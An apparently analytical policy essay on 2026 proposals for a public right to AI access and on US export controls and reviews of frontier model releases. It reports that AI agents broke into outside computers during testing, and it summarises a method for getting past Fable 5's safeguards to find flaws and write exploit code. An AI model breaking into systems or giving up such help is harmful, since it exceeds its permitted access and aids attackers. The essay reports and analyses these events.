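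Generative AI has probably not reached that point. The South Korean government estimates that 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, use it (Nam, 2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). So more than half the country still works, studies and deals with officials without it. This could change quickly if employers began to require AI skills, or if public offices took applications mainly through AI agents.

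The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, cites a Washington Post report that people in affluent areas of the United States use AI more than people in disadvantaged regions. The cause of this gap could be price, poor broadband, lack of skills or lack of interest, and making AI free would remove only the price barrier.

*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a model that is available and one that people can use in practice. Users need enough computing power or money, an interface they can use, and a model that works in their language. A free subscription is less useful to someone if the model works poorly in their language.

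Inequality may be even greater in how much AI people use than in whether they use it at all. Frazier expects the largest companies to spend millions of dollars on tokens, the unit in which providers charge for use. *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) is by a fairly well-off British journalist who keeps running out of tokens.

### Two meanings of a "Right to AI"

Two proposals from 2025 share the name "Right to AI" but have different aims. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that people should have a say in the AI systems that affect them. They draw on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued that residents should shape their city instead of leaving it to planners and markets.

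Mushkani and colleagues rank ways of governing AI by how much power the public has. At the bottom, people are only consumers, who may fill in a survey. Above that, companies take some public feedback into account, and higher still, government sets the rules. At the top, citizens control the system through bodies such as assemblies and local data trusts. A family that uses the reading tutor for free would still be at the bottom. Under citizen control, parents and teachers could help decide what the tutor teaches and what happens to the children's recordings.

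One of their examples is WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it gave higher priority to organisations serving poor communities with little access to food than the human-led method had. This is good evidence that public participation can improve a system with one clear task, but weaker evidence that it can improve general-purpose models, whose millions of users want different things.

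Mushkani and colleagues suggest that in critical fields such as healthcare and aviation, communities set the goals while specialists handle technical details. Communities would also help decide which risks are acceptable, a question that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves to the provider. The researchers leave open who would pay for this.

OpenAI's proposal is about the use of AI. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, compares AI to electricity and clean water and argues that useful, free AI tools should be widely available. He explicitly excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He also wants AI systems to be tested and held to account, and users to be able to switch providers and take their data with them.

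The exclusion is sensible and matches how companies now release a restricted model to the public and a fuller one to vetted users. But Lehane doesn't define its limits or say who must supply the free tools. His most specific requests are for governments to open up their data, speed up planning for data centres and buy more AI. He notes that most OpenAI users are already on free tiers, but his proposal wouldn't stop the company from closing them.

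The Manila Bulletin column *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) proposes a right to "capable, safe AI", a right to opt out, and human involvement in high-stakes uses. The last two would help people such as job applicants, who never use the tool that ranks them but might gain a lot from having a person read their applications.

### Shares, rations and allowances

On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", which would give people computing power instead of the cash they would get from a basic income. Frazier describes it as a monthly slice of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, for every citizen. Altman said that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it. Resale would let poor people earn money from compute they don't need. It would also let one buyer collect thousands of slices, so the small size of each slice would no longer limit what anyone could do with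 the model.

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that the public has a claim on AI because companies trained it on knowledge that the public produced. They compare this to patents and copyrights, which expire so that everyone can eventually use the work. But unlimited use could consume energy that later generations will need, so the right they propose would guarantee fair access today and also cap energy use.

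Under a cap, someone has to divide the remaining capacity, and one rule they mention is max-min fairness. Suppose a system can answer 12 requests, and three people want 2, 5 and 10. An equal share is 4 each, but the first person needs only 2, so the other two split the remaining 10 and get 5 each. Only the heaviest user gets less than they asked for. If everyone instead got the same fraction of their request, the heaviest user would get about 7, and the other two would also get less than they asked for.

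How soon anyone would need to ration AI is less clear. Crowcroft and colleagues imagine 1.47 billion phone users whose phones each send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion a second in total. Sixty requests a second is a lot for one phone. If each phone sent one request a minute, the total would be about 25 million a second, 3,600 times lower. Crowcroft and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act for sorting systems by risk without guaranteeing access to them, but the right of access they propose would not include risk classes.

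Frazier's "token floor" is the most concrete of these plans. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. Every American would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of these providers. Frazier imagines a taqueria owner whose landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, while her own free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With the allowance, she could get legal help from one model and a business plan from another.

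He has some evidence that the legal help would be good. In research by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, law professors compared answers to complex legal questions and preferred the AI's to a fellow professor's 75% of the time. In *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, Markovic accepts that AI will be an increasingly important source of legal help but calls the more optimistic hopes too simplistic. Even with good answers, Maria would still have to collect evidence, meet the deadlines and appear in court to defend herself.

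| Proposal | What people could claim, and from whom | Which systems qualify | Who pays | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushkani and colleagues | A say in AI, from those who build and govern it | Those that affect a community | Left open | Communities set goals, specialists handle details |
| Lehane | Free tools, from no named supplier | "Useful" ones | Not specified | No unmediated access to the most advanced |
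| Altman | A share of computing power, apparently from OpenAI | A future OpenAI model | Not specified | Not specified |
| Crowcroft and colleagues | A fair share of AI within energy limits, under a new civil right | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Frazier | Monthly tokens, from the federal government | Models from certified providers | AI companies, or an existing telecoms fund | Depends on certification |

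### Malta, Malaysia and South Korea

Some governments already offer people free access to AI. In May 2026, the Government of Malta (2026) announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot for people who complete a course of about two hours. According to Min (2026), citizens and residents with an account in the national online identity system can apply.

More than 29,000 people registered in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that by November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished the course. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* gives Malta's population as about 575,000, so roughly one person in 18 had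 qualified. The course probably helps beginners more than a subscription alone would, but it may also discourage the people least at ease with computers.

The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister made the offer in July 2026 to people aged 18 to 30. Abd. Halim (2026), in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*, reported another 100,000 subscriptions in October after an encouraging response. The scheme doesn't guarantee access because the number of subscriptions is fixed and they can run out.

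South Korea's plan comes closest to guaranteeing everyone access to AI. The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote in July that access to AI "should now be regarded as a basic right" (Bahk (2026), in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). The programme covers all 52 million people and runs through 2030 (Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch free services on 15 December, and The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) describes a general chatbot combined with agents that connect to government systems.

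The state lends the companies advanced chips. In return, they must keep "essential" functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out, though they may charge for premium features. The Maltese and Malaysian offers include no such duty. Its value depends on which functions count as essential, and a company will want to classify its best features as premium.

Nam worked out how many people one operator could serve with the 256 chips that the state planned to allocate to each. The calculation assumes that a chip produces 10,000 tokens a second, that each user asks four questions a day with 500-token answers, and that peak demand is six times the average:

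256 × 10,000 × 86,400 ÷ 6 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 18.4 million users a day.

That is plenty for a new chatbot, but the government wants to give everyone a personal agent from 2027 to help with finances, learning and retirement planning. If each person's agent used 20,000 tokens a day, the same chips could serve only 1.8 million people, and fewer with larger models.

### What certification would have to decide

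Under Frazier's plan, the Treasury could sign contracts only after someone had decided which providers to certify, but Frazier gives no criteria for certification. An official could check that a company is solvent, protects its customers' data and honours the tokens. These checks would keep out fraudsters but would not determine which models people could buy. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable to anyone but sells Mythos, its flaw-finding model, only to vetted users. If the allowance covered everything a certified provider sells, any recipient could claim Mythos. To prevent that, someone would have to put each model in a risk class.

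Use-based classes would be awkward for this purpose, because the authority would have to monitor what people did with their tokens. Capability tests would fit better, because they could exclude models that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks. The authority could also accept, without vetting, whatever companies already offer the public. That would take little work, but the companies' own safety frameworks would then determine which models the public had a right to use.

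A low risk class is also not enough to justify public spending on an AI system. A horoscope generator harms almost nobody, but few taxpayers would want to pay for everyone to have one. Supporters of access therefore add a second condition, that the AI be "useful", "capable" or "essential", but they don't propose a way to test whether a system meets it.

For a single-purpose product, "beneficial" could mean proven to work, as it does for a medicine. The publisher of a reading tutor could give it to half of a large group of pupils for a year, then compare how well the two halves read. Such a trial would be much harder for a general-purpose model because its developer might replace it before the year was over.

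An agency could instead weigh all of a model's benefits against all its harms, as Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted for licensing decisions. Officials would have to weigh the benefit of one person's better school marks against the harm of another's bad medical advice. They could also call a tool harmful because they disliked its political slant.

The simplest answer is to let users decide whether a model is "beneficial". Maria can judge whether a model helps her business, and with tokens that work anywhere, she can switch if it doesn't. The authority would then only have to judge the danger, especially to other people, and perhaps set a minimum standard of quality. This seems the most workable approach for adults. It works less well for young children, who cannot tell whether a tutor is teaching them anything, so a guarantee for schools should require evidence from trials.

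### What an allowance would cost

A telephone or broadband subsidy can reach many people and still end within a few years if it has no permanent source of money. The Affordable Connectivity Program, an American broadband discount, supported more than 23 million households, according to the software company Cerillion, but it ended in 2024 when the money from Congress ran out. The Lifeline programme, which offers a smaller discount, has helped poor American households pay for telephone service since 1985 and now covers broadband too. Telecoms companies pay for it through the Universal Service Fund.

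Earlier telephone subsidies are a less useful guide to classifying AI systems by risk. They paid for a connection, and no official had to approve what people said on the telephone. An AI allowance pays for the answers themselves, so it raises a safety question that mostly did not arise with the earlier subsidies.

For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose the United States offered an allowance to its 270 million adults. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* gives $15 per user per month as the normal licence fee for government customers, which the company waived in September 2026. If an allowance cost the same, the yearly bill would be:

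| Who is eligible | Share who take it up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100% | $48.6 billion |
| All adults | 50% | $24.3 billion |
| All adults | 5.6%, as in Malta so far | $2.7 billion |
| The poorest fifth | 50% | $4.9 billion |

Paying by the token could be cheaper or far more expensive. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, Nam's four short answers a day would cost about $29 a year, excluding the smaller charge for input. An agent that produced 100,000 tokens a day would cost $1,460 a year. "Access to AI" could mean either level of use, so a law would have to set the size of the allowance.

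Frazier suggests two ways to pay. One is to redirect part of the Universal Service Fund, which spends roughly $8 billion a year. Even the allowance for the poorest fifth would take more than half of that, and much of the loss would fall on people who still lack the broadband they need to use AI. The other is a levy on the revenue of frontier companies. Raising $24.3 billion with a 10% levy would require $243 billion of revenue, and the companies would probably pass some of the cost to paying customers. The levy is still the better choice because it doesn't take money away from internet access.

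### Objections

Critics can fairly call some of these schemes a subsidy to the largest AI companies. Malta's free year resembles an introductory offer, after which OpenAI and Microsoft can start charging people who have grown used to their products. The government may have negotiated a very good price, but outsiders cannot check. The economy minister, citing commercially sensitive information, refused to publish the OpenAI agreement and offered only to show it in confidence to the opposition MP who had asked for it (Illum).

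Frazier's answer is to let people spend their tokens with any certified provider. This helps, but certification, like other permits, will favour large companies, and many people will choose the brand they already know. South Korea goes further by requiring each operator to give at least 30% of its AI use to Korean models from other companies.

Felix Chen and Mihir Kshirsagar find that societies gained from past infrastructure booms when the assets outlasted their builders and regulation stopped a few owners from taking the later profits (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure*, 2026). A token allowance meets neither condition by itself, because the tokens are gone once someone uses them and their price depends on how well the Treasury bargains.

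Another worry is dependence on foreign suppliers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026) reports that nearly 23 million South Koreans used ChatGPT in February, and that the government wants to reduce the country's reliance on foreign platforms. Malta's scheme increases such reliance, which is risky because US export controls have already interrupted access to one of Anthropic's models. South Korea's preference for domestic models reduces this risk but could leave its people with a weaker service, although its science minister promises to match the quality of global companies.

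Many people already have free AI. If half the people who took up an allowance were already content with a free service, the cost of helping each of the others would double. A guarantee is most useful to people like Maria who keep reaching the limits of a free tier, and to everyone if companies withdraw those tiers. South Korea's approach may be cheaper than buying subscriptions, because its companies must keep a basic service free and can earn money from their other services.

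The most serious objection is that the authority may guarantee a system it has wrongly judged safe. Nam's 18.4 million users would receive about 74 million answers a day. If one answer in a million led to serious harm, a system that had passed its tests would cause 74 such cases every day. People may also trust a service more because the state recommends it. Solaiman points out that ease of use also helps people with bad intentions, citing the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after using ChatGPT. Nearly all these plans would cover ordinary chatbots like ChatGPT.

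The wording of the guarantee can limit the damage. If people have a right to one named product, officials will hesitate to withdraw it because that would break a promise. If the right is to AI of a certain standard, officials can suspend a faulty model at once, and people can spend their allowance on another. This works better with Frazier's many providers than with Malta's two products, as long as the other models don't share the fault.

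## US government power over the release of models, 2026

No American statute requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model. In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model because officials asked it to.

### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a risk class called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models belong in it. The director consults other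 officials and relies on classified tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities.

This system classifies models by capability, using a secret threshold. The flaw-finder would very likely be a covered model, but its developer could not work that out alone. The class is also narrow, and would exclude a model that helped people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking.

Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could:

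- ask the government whether a model still in development belongs in the class
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day review comes before the trusted partners get the model, so the companies that would use it for defence also have to wait. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, a full review would use up roughly an eighth of the time defenders have before attackers can download something similar. The government could make up for some of the lost time by repairing its own systems during the review.

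Officials most often quote section 3(c) of the order, which provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, as section 5(a) expressly provides. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce any part of the order in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue the government for breaching section 3(c).

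The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It did not entitle these organizations to anything.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export or transfer of either model. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

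The order still allowed Americans to use the models without a licence. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

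The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company checked the report, three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

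If those tests are right, the Amazon method gave an attacker almost nothing new, and an export control could not keep that ability from foreigners who already had Kimi. But the tests are Anthropic's, and the company had a strong incentive to play the problem down. The tests also cover only one method. The government may have worried that a second method would unlock the abilities Fable's safeguards were meant to block, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. It never published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence for this concern.

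The legal basis was also unusual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the Commerce Department regularly sends private "is-informed" letters telling companies they need a licence for particular exports. Most have concerned chips and chipmaking equipment for named buyers in China, and none had previously covered every foreigner in the world.

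According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the second risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it raises three doubts:

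- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Someone who uses Fable remotely never receives a copy. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as no export at all, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, whereas the letter applied to a Canadian as much as to a Russian.

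The second doubt seems the most serious, because Congress would hardly need to debate a new power that the department already had.

### How access came back

Mythos returned before Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement. Quartz (2026) puts their number at roughly 100 organisations. Fable remained unavailable to everyone, and Anthropic's security partners in other countries had to wait. This order makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who is using a model, since officials could identify the exempted organisations but not Fable's users.

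On 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick explained that officials had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Users worldwide regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So users got back a slightly less useful model, and most of those affected had nothing to do with security research.

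Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards. It was still "coordinating" with officials on which other partners could have Mythos, though no licence was then required for any of them.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. On 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the change. It also says this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders.

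In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, was below the Critical level for cybersecurity. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. CNN also cited a memo, first reported by The Information, in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

The preview lasted 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had a "green light", and two days later the model went on general release. A White House official denied this account, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

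Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). If OpenAI made many changes to satisfy officials, the talks affected the product as well as its release date.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

In July a person familiar with the plans told CNBC that a new federal programme, Gold Eagle, would decide which partners could join the launch of a new model. Quartz pointed out that this would make the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak uncertain, since the companies themselves choose the partners for both. The White House again replied that it doesn't approve releases. One anonymous source is weak evidence for a programme of that size, but the claim is consistent with what had just happened with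 Mythos and GPT-5.6.

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

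The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to fail them, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the government would interest its enemies. But officials could publish the procedure, including how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can object, without revealing any tests.

Secrecy also affects who can compete. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the rules are large, that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published. A large company with staff in Washington can ask officials what they want, but a small one may not learn that its model is covered until it is ready to release it. If the small company planned to publish the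 weights, it could not agree to a trial period with selected partners and then withdraw the model.

In September, attention moved from hackers to the AI systems themselves, after companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computers during testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made that decision itself, and it withheld Astra for longer than the government had withheld GPT-5.6.

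On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, use outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress may later turn these steps into law. It does not cover who may use a model, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

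As of December, Anthropic does not need an export licence to release its models to the public. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are on general sale, though the companies still vet users before giving them access to the fuller cyber capabilities. But the June order has no end date, and the Commerce Department could still send another letter after withdrawing the earlier one.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

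The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. In its view, the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the model may be released to the public.

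People with different politics share this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning think tank, calls the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the export controls alone.

Of the four main steps, only the letter to Anthropic legally required a company to wait for an answer.

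| Step | Could the company go ahead without an answer? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | No, if any foreigner would have access | Switched both models off |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Yes, legally | Waited 13 days |
| Voluntary framework, August | Yes, under the June order | Terms are secret |
| Accord, 29 September | Yes | Promised audits and controls |

The letter of 12 June imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, so "de facto" is too weak a term for it. The requirement covered two models from one company and lasted 18 days.

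GPT-5.6 is the harder case. The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival, Anthropic, lose its best product overnight on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. OpenAI knew officials could send the same letter again, which made their request hard to refuse. However, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, so some cooperation would probably have happened anyway. The letter better explains why OpenAI accepted a delay that it openly disliked.

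The Center's claim about standards is the weakest part of its argument. A licensing system normally tells applicants what they have to show. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements in June, and the final terms for Fable seem to have come from two weeks of negotiation. It is fair to say that the government exercised licensing power in June and July, but whether it has run a licensing system since August is unknown, because the framework that would settle the question is secret.

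The informal arrangement could be worse for developers than most of the formal systems proposed in 2023 and 2024. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have given applicants published criteria, a decision within 60 days and an appeal. OpenAI had none of these, but it did get an answer in 13 days, and a formal agency might have taken longer.

Informal power is also easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but points to the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies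 to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. That dispute is a reason to doubt the motive for the June letter, but it doesn't show that the security concern was invented. The similar treatment of OpenAI soon afterwards is some evidence against a personal grudge.

### What a statute would have to settle

Anthropic and its critics agree in part on the government's power to block models. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, if officials disclose their actions, courts can review them and Congress can perhaps override them. The Center names the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. A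 Senate draft would let the government block models it finds unsafe, and Anthropic has its own draft. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report.

The proposed FRONTIER Act sets duties by the size of the developer, so it would not cover a flaw-finding model built by a small company. A proposed power to block unsafe models would cover it, because that power depends on the model itself. But small developers would be less certain whether the law applied to them, because they could not tell from their accounts.

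A kill switch raises a different problem from blocking a new model, because it stops a system that people already use, which can break a product or interrupt work in a hospital. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for a shutdown, or to set a shorter time limit on it. The letter of 12 June did the reverse by recalling a model three days after release with no stated end date, while GPT-5.6 went through two weeks of tests and meetings before its public launch.

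Anthropic's draft sets its harm threshold at 50 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in almost the same numbers. Critics can object that this threshold excludes many harms. An attack that closed one hospital for a week and killed ten patients would not meet it, nor would the slow harm from a ranking tool that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants. They can also object that a company that must already plan for the California threshold would give up little by accepting it in federal law. The argument for the threshold is that the power to remove a model from millions of users should be reserved for very large harms, and that other laws can deal with hospitals and hiring.

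Proof is a bigger difficulty, because officials have to predict harm before a model is released. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that a model will contribute to a billion-dollar attack within a year. They could not block it under a law that requires such an attack to be more likely than not. But if the law lets them act whenever they cannot rule the attack out, they could block nearly every frontier model, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The standard of proof Congress chose between these extremes would matter more than whether it set the threshold at 50 deaths or 100.

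A scoring method that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could make such judgements less arbitrary, at least for methods of getting round a model's safeguards. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the method takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the same method makes possible.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attack then needs.
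- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find the method.

The Amazon method would get a mixed score. According to Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was close to zero and the breadth was small. But the method should score high on ease, because by Anthropic's description it was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which takes hardly any skill. The result would depend on how much capability gain counts relative to ease. A company would want capability gain to count most, because it could then defend a weak safeguard by pointing to a rival's weaker one.

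The existing arrangements and the Center's proposal also differ in who decides and who can object.

| | Who decides | What officials must establish | How to object | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | A security need or an unacceptable risk of diversion | Negotiate, or sue on narrow grounds | Can receive a letter like anyone else |
| Voluntary framework | NSA director | A score on classified tests | No route in the June order | Mostly have not seen the terms |
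| Center for American Progress | Executive branch, for a limited time | Not specified | Courts, and perhaps Congress | Safeguards would also cover open models |

The NSA understands cyberattacks as well as any agency, so it is a natural choice to run the tests. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws. The framework could give the NSA up to 30 days with such a model before most defenders see it. The June order requires rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use a model during that time, but the public cannot read them. It would be better for an agency with no interest in attack, such as CAISI, to make the final decision, with advice from the NSA.

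Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement that needs no new statute. Once the Commerce Department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them as a general export control. Developers would then know roughly which models the control covered, and the department could no longer apply it to one company alone.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI through disclosure and oversight, and don't require a licence. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney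 general must go to court to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for incident reports.

If these laws had been the only ones in force, Anthropic could have kept Fable online in June while it investigated the Amazon report. That would have suited users and, if Anthropic's account is right, done no harm. But it would also have left the decision to the company that made the product. A regulator that can't stop a release has to rely on publicity and the prospect of a fine, which may not be enough.

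Lau and colleagues report that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September under which the state will certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. This works somewhat like licensing, but for evaluators and auditors; the models still need no approval. If outside audits become normal under the September accord, companies and the public will at least be able to see which auditors a state has checked.

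Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would resemble a licence condition, but it would not apply to other developers, however dangerous their models. OpenAI would get a full hearing first, which Anthropic did not get in June.

### What users can do when a model disappears

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the federal government. Legion is a small American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that Legion told the court it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was "integral" to its platform, and that the directive went beyond the export-control statute. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would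 also seek an injunction.

Legion's argument about the statute is serious, given the doubts over remote access, but its legal position is difficult. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but cannot win merely by showing that the decision was unreasonable or that the evidence was poor, even though poor evidence was the main complaint of Fable's users.

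Lawsuits are also likely to be too slow to help users. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for a judge to suspend. Courts take much longer than a week, even when the plaintiff is well funded. In Anthropic's own case over the supply-chain designation, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) came about six months after the government acted. By then the judge had the government's full record, and called it "slim". Making officials produce their reasons is a real benefit of judicial review, but it would have come far too late for a company that could not work without Fable for 19 days.

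The First Amendment might give users a stronger legal argument. In thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks which cases would best show that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could bring them. He doesn't expect this to be easy. A novelist or journalist who lost a writing tool would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than a company that scans code. But courts usually defer more to the government on national security, and the June letter was aimed at hacking skills, which judges may be slow to treat as speech.

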